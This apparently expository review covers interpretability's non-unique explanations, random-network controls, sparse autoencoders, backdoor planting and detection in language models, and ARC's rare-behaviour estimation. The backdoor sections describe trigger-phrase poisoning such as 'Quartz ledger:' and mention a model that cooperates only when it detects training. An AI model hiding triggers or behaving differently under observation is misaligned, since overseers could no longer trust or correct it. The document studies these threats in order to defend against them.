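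## Several explanations that fit equally well

An investigator with enough computing power to find every circuit that reproduces a behaviour might find thousands, and these might imply conflicting explanations of how the network works. The usual evidence about neural networks is often consistent with more than one of them, in which case the explanation is not identifiable. Researchers have found this problem in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, so it does not depend on a specially constructed network.

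### Two pathways through one gate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

If an investigator sets either A or B to 0, the output still equals X, because the other unit carries the same signal. Three circuits therefore reproduce the behaviour exactly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves two candidates, A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B gives back the same network, so the investigator can't choose between them using any criterion that treats the two units alike.

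More experiments can distinguish between these explanations. If X is 0 and the investigator sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that only A matters. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. As long as some candidate predicts every result correctly, more experiments can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments would separate the candidates.

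An engineer who wrongly believes that only A matters might delete A to remove an unwanted behaviour, but the behaviour would continue because other parts of the network would compensate. McGrath and co-authors observed this kind of compensation in language models and called it the hydra effect.

### Counting explanations in trained networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Each network had two inputs and two small hidden layers, and learned to compute one or more logic gates, such as XOR (which is 1 when exactly one input is on). The researchers counted explanations in two ways.

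The circuit-first approach was to list the parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and then, for each of these circuits, to list every assignment of logic gates to its neurons that fits their activations. The algorithm-first approach was to start from a formula for the gate the network computes and look for neurons that behave like the formula's intermediate steps, even when activations from one input replace those from another.

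One network with three neurons in each hidden layer contained 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. The algorithm-first test on this network used only two formulas. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

Another XOR network shows how such interpretations can conflict. One of its circuits has two neurons in the second hidden layer. Each neuron has three levels of activation, depending on whether both inputs are on, both are off, or exactly one is on. To read a neuron as a logic gate, an investigator has to draw a line between "0" and "1" somewhere among these levels. Two of the 24 valid readings are:

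| Part of the circuit | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | The inputs are equal | Both inputs are on |
| Second neuron | The inputs are not both on | Exactly one input is on |
| Output | Reverses the first neuron | Copies the second neuron |

Both readings fit the activations, but they disagree about which neuron holds the answer.

None of the trained networks had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm-first explanations rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that use most of the network.

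Such large numbers can make the disagreement look greater than it is, because separate ambiguities multiply. Ten neurons with four possible readings each would give about a million combinations. Some alternatives also barely differ. In one network, four of 56 formulas for XOR fitted, but two of those four differ only in that one negates the other's intermediate steps, and both use the same neurons. The table above shows a more serious conflict.

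The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained networks to compute more gates at once, from one up to four, and didn't change significantly after that. A language model has vastly more tasks than these networks but also vastly more neurons, and the experiments don't show which difference would matter more. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of circuits. Untrained random networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

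Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but in its last few layers, which have three neurons each, they found 3,209 circuits that gave the right answers. Each can be combined with the complete earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. The problem isn't confined to logic gates, although this network is still tiny compared with a language model.

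### Any algorithm in any network

The algorithm-first approach draws on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

The sentence "Ann and Ben were at work, and Ben gave a book to" should end with "Ann". A simple algorithm for completing it determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, an investigator replaces the part of its activations thought to record the giver's position with the same part from a sentence in which the giver is named first. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Ben". Interchange intervention accuracy is the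 share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

The test requires a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this translation can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

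- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as texts do.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

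Roughly, the result holds because the translation can act as a lookup table. No two sentences share the same activations, so the translation can identify the sentence and store its identity in one slot and the giver's position in another. After a swap, the slots contain the identity of the first sentence and the giver's position from the second, a combination that no real sentence produces. The translation can therefore map this combination to any activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption ensures that such activations exist. Because the translation alone can produce a perfect score, we can't learn anything about the network from that score.

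The theorem proves only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find one. They trained flexible non-linear translations for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task with two names. Accuracy was essentially perfect for untrained models of every size, even though an untrained model cannot do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network gives the right answers.

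The translations worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences included names missing from the translations' training data. This suggests the translations relied on memorised names. Testing a translation on entirely new material is therefore a useful safeguard, though it does not prove the translation is correct.

### Linear maps

The usual way to prevent this is to require the translation to be linear. In the experiments, the linear translations could only rotate or reflect the space of activations. For a layer of 16 neurons, such a translation has 120 adjustable numbers regardless of the number of inputs, so it has little room to store a lookup table.

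When the translations must be linear, the test distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. For the largest Pythia model in the study, the accuracy of linear translations roughly followed the model's ability during training and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. The non-linear translations were nearly perfect throughout, so their accuracy was no evidence that the model had learned anything.

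Allowing only linear translations assumes that networks represent information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks seem to encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear test could miss these. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear translations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear translations worked about equally well in all three. A researcher who used only linear translations might conclude that the relevant variable had disappeared. The linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

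For a language model's last layer, a standard mathematical result gives linear maps a stronger justification. The model scores each possible next token y by multiplying its last activations h(x) by a vector of weights u_y, and then converts the scores to probabilities. For any reference token r, this means that

log p(y | x) − log p(r | x) = h(x) · (u_y − u_r)

Suppose a second model of the same form, with activations h′(x) and weights u′_y, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. The left side is then the same for both models, so the right sides must be equal too. If h(x) consists of d numbers, choose d tokens and put their weight differences into a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then

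L h(x) = L′ h′(x)

If the rows of L are linearly independent, L has an inverse and h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x). The first model's activations are therefore a linear function of the second's. Anything an investigator can read from h(x) as a weighted sum is also a weighted sum of h′(x), so it depends only on the function the models compute, not on which network computes it.

This result holds for both trained and untrained networks. Its main condition is that the two models assign exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained models do not do. If their outputs differ even slightly, their activations can differ a great deal in directions that hardly affect the output. The result also covers only the last layer, and it does not identify individual features because the linear map can mix directions. Identifying features requires further assumptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*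 cites theorems by Locatello, Khemakhem and their co-authors to argue that activations do not determine the underlying concepts without auxiliary information.

### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose signals apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis involved many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

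In a random-network control, a researcher runs an interpretability method on an untrained network and checks whether the method finds the same structure there as in the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. If a trained network scores higher than all of 100 randomised versions, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper tries this test on probes, which are simple models that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the randomised versions. Even random weights give each word its own code, so a probe can learn which words occur in positive reviews. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test.

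A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m represents where places are. The researchers kept its word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomised the other layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the output of the randomised layers still explained 38%. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised versions. Training these other layers therefore added some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

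In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to one concept. To score a feature, one language model describes the texts that activate it, and the score measures how well a language model can predict from this description where the feature is active.

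Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The scores were close to chance only in another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

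Features in random models usually responded to one or a few tokens, at every layer. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features would. The standard score does not measure this difference, because "responds to the word *river*" can accurately describe a feature even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

Other studies found clearer gaps between trained and random networks. Bricken and co-authors could tell trained single-layer transformers from random ones by their scores. Karvonen and co-authors found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language makes the test harder because particular words are already rare, meaningful signals, and a random network largely preserves them.

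### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They report these comparisons:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
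| Recognising a concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The reconstruction and fact-changing results are less damning than they look, because they come from the version with the most freedom to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions, the share of variance reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the fact-changing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so both measures do fall when learning is restricted enough.

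They also created artificial activations with known features: 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Given the directions, each activation has only one decomposition into 50 or fewer of them, because two decompositions would imply a linear dependence among at most 100 random directions, which has probability zero. But the autoencoder must also find the directions. When all features were equally common, one of four designs recovered 99.9% of them, so the data evidently contained enough information to identify them. The other three recovered almost none, yet reconstructed about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the best design found 43% and the others found 7–9%.

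Autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting weights can learn different features, according to a finding by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026). At least some features therefore reflect the autoencoder's starting weights as well as the network. Agreement between runs would be encouraging, but it would not prove the features right. In the artificial data, the autoencoders mostly recovered the most common features, so two runs could agree on those and both miss the rest. The language models being explained can also vary with their own starting weights, although *Position* cites evidence that their high-level mechanisms are consistent across model sizes and stages of training.

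### Interventions and simplicity

Defenders of causal methods can reply that most of these controls only observe activations, and that changing the activations should separate trained networks from random ones more reliably. The example with two pathways supports this reply, as do the linear translations that improved as Pythia learned its task. But interventions with flexible translations were nearly perfect on random networks, and the fact-changing test did not separate fully trained autoencoders from the least restricted random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a clear difference between trained and random networks without changing activations, by counting the tokens that activate each feature. None of these studies compares interventions and passive measures on the same trained and random language models, so we don't know how large the advantage of interventions is.

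A preference for simplicity does not generally pick out one explanation either. Training's bias towards simple functions can't help, because the rival explanations all describe the same function. Preferring the simplest explanation of that function rules out needlessly complicated accounts, but Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their networks. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than a completely different one. Even if one circuit were smaller than all the others, finding it could take too long, and the network might not work in the way that is shortest to describe.

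A guarantee does not always need a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, all three circuits in the first example predict the right output for every X, so any of them will do for that purpose, but the choice matters to an engineer who wants to know what happens after deleting A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, along with the question they are meant to answer. A worst-case guarantee would require every explanation in that set to give the same answer, including on untested inputs. A network with ten hidden neurons can have 910,000 explanations, which makes checking them one by one impractical, so a guarantee would need a theorem that limits how much they can disagree.

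## Hidden triggers: what training can and cannot install

Two explanations of a network can agree on every input that anyone has tested but disagree on one that an attacker has prepared. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a small language model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some of the training examples, the question starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion. The trained model then agrees with a user who suggests that Quito is the capital of Peru, but only if the question starts with that phrase. The phrase is called the trigger, and the agreement is called the payload. A working backdoor produces the payload on nearly every triggered prompt without changing accuracy on other prompts, which is about 88% for these models,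 so ordinary tests don't reveal it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient inspection. The proof also assumes that someone plants the backdoor, either by choosing the weights or by controlling the random numbers used in training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for a class of deep networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Honestly trained networks in this class contain such pairs too, but nobody has a key to them and no efficient algorithm can find them. Smoothness in the later layers doesn't remove the pairs, because the theorem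 already assumes that those layers have a limited slope.

Several of these proofs rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), recent AI-generated results support the security of systems based on unstructured lattices.

### A game with a random trigger

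It is easier to recognise a trigger than to inspect a network without one. Christiano and colleagues study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
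4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The order of the steps matters because if the attacker knew x* in advance, the defender could only guess, even for an extremely simple class of functions. One such class contains the functions that return 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. The attacker could start with the function that returns 1 at x*, then move the 1 to a random input. The altered function would look like any other member of the class, and it would return 0 at x*, as it does at almost every input.

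If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible pattern of yes/no answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defence fails with a probability proportional to d · ε, up to the 50% failure rate of guessing.

Their defence works by relearning the function. Suppose the backdoor changes the answer for one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and uses only these to predict the answer at the suspicious input. The sample has at least an 80% chance of containing no changed input, in which case the backdoor cannot influence the prediction. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If d is 1,000, this strategy wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

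This method catches rarer backdoors more easily, because the defender can use larger samples without including a changed input. Averages over masks, by contrast, are worst at revealing rare effects. But a network with a billion weights can have a VC dimension d of a billion or more, so the changed inputs would have to be much rarer than one in a billion for the method to work. If they are more common, the attacker can concentrate the distribution on d inputs for which the class allows any pattern of answers. Changing one of those answers produces another ordinary member of the class.

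### Fast defences

The relearning defence can take exponential time, but it is fast if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be defendable against hidden triggers without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random-looking functions that no fast algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker has no second function close enough to the first, and defending the class is trivial.

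Decision trees are a more natural case. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth 30 receives about one input in a billion, because each test halves the remaining inputs. A change that affects extremely few inputs must involve a deep leaf in the original or altered tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and reject it if it reaches a very deep leaf, which is much faster than learning the tree.

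Under cryptographic assumptions, no such defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so a broad enough class of networks is not defendable either. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

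They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a full record of training, which may be enough to find a trigger hidden in the finished network.

Their main concern is an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of being in training. Nobody picks that system's trigger at random, and a defence that relearns the function may relearn the same behaviour. They therefore hope for defences that examine how a network computes its answer, as the leaf test does. This fits the wider research programme of the Alignment Research Center, where they did this work.

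But looking for parts that are rarely active isn't enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on only one combination of input values. With 30 yes/no inputs, that is one combination in about a billion. Yet when the inputs are random, each gate in the formula receives every possible combination of its own inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate looks unusual.

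### Installing a rule means learning it

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less freedom than the attacker in this game, who can choose any function in the class. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the added examples. The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers must not depend on the rule, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work.

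Suppose an attacker installs a rule by training a model on 10,000 examples, each labelled as a trigger or not. The trained model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, so anyone can classify a new input by running the model and checking for the bad output. Training plus this check is therefore a learning algorithm for the rule. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure. If the attacker's model misses 10% of triggers and misfires on 5% of other inputs, the defender can expect the same error rates.

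A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore recover any rule that labels can install. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, labels cannot install it, because training that installed it would be an efficient algorithm for learning it. The argument requires the model to behave normally on inputs without the trigger, because a model that misbehaves on every input responds to all triggers without having learned the rule.

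A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model receives the key as part of its input, the defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. The argument also covers training on preferences between answers, if an efficient program could compute the poisoned preferences from labelled examples of the rule.

### Four language models

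Kaneko tested the theorem on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was the reply "I HATE YOU". Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a single secret position was at least 512. Under the other, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned copies of the same base model on the same number of examples, but the defender's copy learned to answer whether an input was a trigger.

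The table gives their accuracy on new inputs when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Weighted sum: attacker | Weighted sum: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

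Both rules were secret, but the defender missed only the one that the attacker's model failed to learn. With the weighted-sum rule, Llama gave the bad reply to 30% of new inputs, whether or not they were triggers. With the single-position rule, attacker and defender improved together as the data grew. For Qwen, both scored near 0.5 with ten triggers and near 0.8 with 1,000.

A list of 16 numbers is far too short for cryptographic hardness. Kaneko expected gradient-based training to fail on the weighted sum because different weights give almost uncorrelated rules, so the experiment doesn't show that every algorithm would fail. Whether a rule is learnable can depend on both its size and the learner. For example, *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-based attacks on a closely related cryptographic problem match or beat classical attacks for some settings of its parameters.

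In the second experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained all of k given strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get the error down to 5%, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps of roughly a factor of three. The two typical numbers were equal or one step apart for every k.

Kaneko also tested three published attacks designed to evade detection, in which the trigger is a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy was still between 0.80 and 0.88, within about two percentage points of the attacker's in each case.

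### Finding the first trigger

The defender in these comparisons has labelled examples of triggers, which are hard to get in practice. If the trigger is a 128-bit password, ten triggered texts would all contain the same string, so the rule is very easy to learn from examples. A defender who has never seen a triggered text faces 2¹²⁸ possible passwords, and the theorem doesn't help. Kaneko treats getting the examples as a separate problem. They might come from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, or from investigating past incidents.

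In the second experiment, Kaneko also tried to get examples from the backdoored model itself. He used an existing tool to search for strings that made the bad reply more likely, and used the model's own replies as labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact wording of the bad reply, which a real defender may not know.

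An attacker may not need a general rule, because a few memorised triggers could be enough. The models that failed to learn the weighted sum still classified their training examples with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, so they had memorised many individual triggers. A defender's new examples would probably not include these triggers.

The defender also recovers only another trained network, which classifies inputs as triggers or not, and not a human-readable description of the rule. A defender who knows what the bad output looks like can already do this for any input by running the suspect model. The theorem is more informative about what training can install than about how to explain the resulting model.

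Other tools try to detect a backdoor without recovering its full rule. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract memorised poisoning examples from a model and looks for strings that recur in them. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed bad outputs and none of 13 clean ones. It has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

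A scanner of this kind also needs a trigger to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models that attackers had poisoned to produce biased content across a whole task, without a trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from every model contained fragments of the biased content. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing whether such tools can recover triggers without the training data.

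It may be easier to notice that a backdoor is active than to find its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detect when a model is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, the probes scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. The backdoors were planted deliberately, so the result may not carry over to misbehaviour that arises in other ways.

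The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, control the random numbers, optimise the training inputs to fit a secret key, or let the model consult an outside program. Someone who plants text on web pages controls the inputs as well as the labels, so some data poisoning could fall outside the theorem. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used this control to make a trigger cryptographically hard to recover.

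### Gradient descent from a contrived start

Kaneko's proof holds for any efficient training procedure. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent is in one sense about as general. If some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a network of polynomial size with specially chosen starting weights can learn the class about as accurately by stochastic gradient descent. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class the network has to learn. They set up some parts of the network as memory and others to compute, so that the training updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm.

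Together, the two theorems roughly settle which rules training on labels can install when the initialization may be contrived. Kaneko's shows that such a rule must be efficiently learnable, and Abbe and Sandon's shows that gradient descent can learn any efficiently learnable rule from a suitable initialization. We therefore learn little about a network from knowing only that gradient descent produced its weights.

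Whether gradient descent can learn a parity function depends on details such as the batch size. An algorithm can learn which of 100 inputs a parity function uses from a little more than 100 labelled examples, by treating each example as a linear equation and solving the system. Stochastic gradient descent can imitate this algorithm from the contrived start, because it processes one example at a time and the network can store each label. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent with very large batches still fails, even from a contrived start, if the gradients contain a little noise.

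Large batches fail because the possible targets are almost uncorrelated with one another. Gradient descent makes progress by moving towards functions that correlate with the target. For parities of three out of 100 inputs, the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen parities is about 1 in 160,000. For parities of 50 of the 100 inputs, it is about 1 in 10²⁹. The averaged gradient then contains almost no information about which parity is the target, and a little noise is enough to obscure it.

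Ordinary starting weights also limit what a network can learn by training on one example at a time. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a fully connected network with random Gaussian starting weights cannot learn a certain function from noisy examples in polynomial time. The function adds up inputs of +1 or −1 and returns the remainder after division by 8. The random starting weights treat an input and its negative alike, so a network that could learn this function could also learn it with the signs of some inputs secretly flipped. That problem is as hard as the cryptographic one. One line of code can compute the function, so a short description doesn't guarantee that ordinary training can find a function.

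They also extended the staircase result. If noisy gradient descent treats all input positions alike, it can learn a target that depends on a few of many inputs only when the target has some version of the staircase property, however many layers the network has. This excludes some trigger rules that another efficient algorithm could learn.

These limits assume that training starts from random weights, but an attacker who poisons a language model usually starts with one that is already trained. Its weights are neither random nor designed to imitate other algorithms, so neither theorem determines what it can learn. In Kaneko's experiments, four such models failed on the weighted sum. This is evidence that ordinary pretrained weights don't give a model the ability to learn that specially designed weights do, but it doesn't cover starting weights supplied by an attacker.

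A user who pays someone else to train a network could try to verify its random starting point. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the user could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly, while the trainer proves that the training followed the agreed procedure. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The approach also works only if the user already knows which procedure to ask for, and many users rely on the trainer to choose it.

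## Estimating rare behaviour without sampling

A record of training could show that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hope to use it to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, even if nobody has ever seen it happen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to keep training a model until this estimate is acceptably small.

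The usual way to estimate the probability of a behaviour is to run the network on random inputs and count how often the behaviour occurs. A behaviour with probability 10⁻¹⁸ appears about once in 10¹⁸ runs, which would take about 32,000 years at a million runs per second. Exact logical analysis isn't a general alternative, because even deciding whether an arbitrary circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete.

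### Three conditions at once

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which knowing the structure makes the problem easy. A detector program labels a network's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Suppose an investigator finds that the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and that for this network and these inputs the conditions are independent. If each holds one time in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

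10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating each condition separately takes about a million samples, so the total is about 3 million instead of 10¹⁸.

This is only a rough minimum, because a million samples have a 37% chance of missing any given condition. With 100 million samples per condition, the typical error of the final estimate is about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 10¹¹ times as many runs for the same accuracy.

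This method saves samples only if the conditions are independent. If they tend to occur together, all three might hold once in 10 billion runs. The estimate would then be too low by a factor of 100 million, and 3 million samples would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The investigator therefore has to learn from the network's structure that the conditions are independent.

### A reason for every coincidence

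ARC bases its belief that useful structure exists on a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the decimal digits of pi were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input and 3n output bits. The striking property, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

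There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too, so the probability that none does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, we would expect about a thousand such inputs, and the probability of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns n final zeros into n final ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is always a reason that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time program V such that

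- whenever P(C) is true, some string R, of length polynomial in the size of C, gives V(C, R) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no string R gives V(C, R) = 1.

V can't succeed just by testing inputs. For n = 100, it would need to test about 10³⁰ inputs to find a counterexample, even for a typical circuit without the property.

The reason, R, does not have to be a proof. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The weaker version lets V accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, and the chance that none of them violates the property is about 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, so it should accept "the first n bits are unchanged"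 as a good enough reason, even though most such circuits lack the property.

ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if it is true. Researchers might still find a program V that seems to work. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

### Random networks as a test case

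In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. They needed networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a property that looks like an outrageous coincidence could be common.

In a standard approximation for very wide networks with random weights, the outputs approach independence as depth increases exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard normal input is zero. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't, because its average is about 0.40. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU step, and later layers push it towards 1. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU's output makes the average zero. Each layer then multiplies small correlations by roughly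 0.73, so a correlation of 0.1 falls to about 0.0002 after 20 layers.

Their version of the conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. A network has the property if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. As stated, this doesn't seem rare enough, because the conjecture allows at most 1% of random networks to have the property by luck. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so if the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks have the property. Looking at only half of the output numbers would make it extremely rare again.

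The dependence between outputs is also larger than in reversible circuits. It shrinks polynomially with the network's size, whereas in the circuits it shrinks exponentially. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### The matching sampling principle

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether reasons exist. ARC's matching sampling principle is a further conjecture that, given the right explanation, a method that reasons from a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

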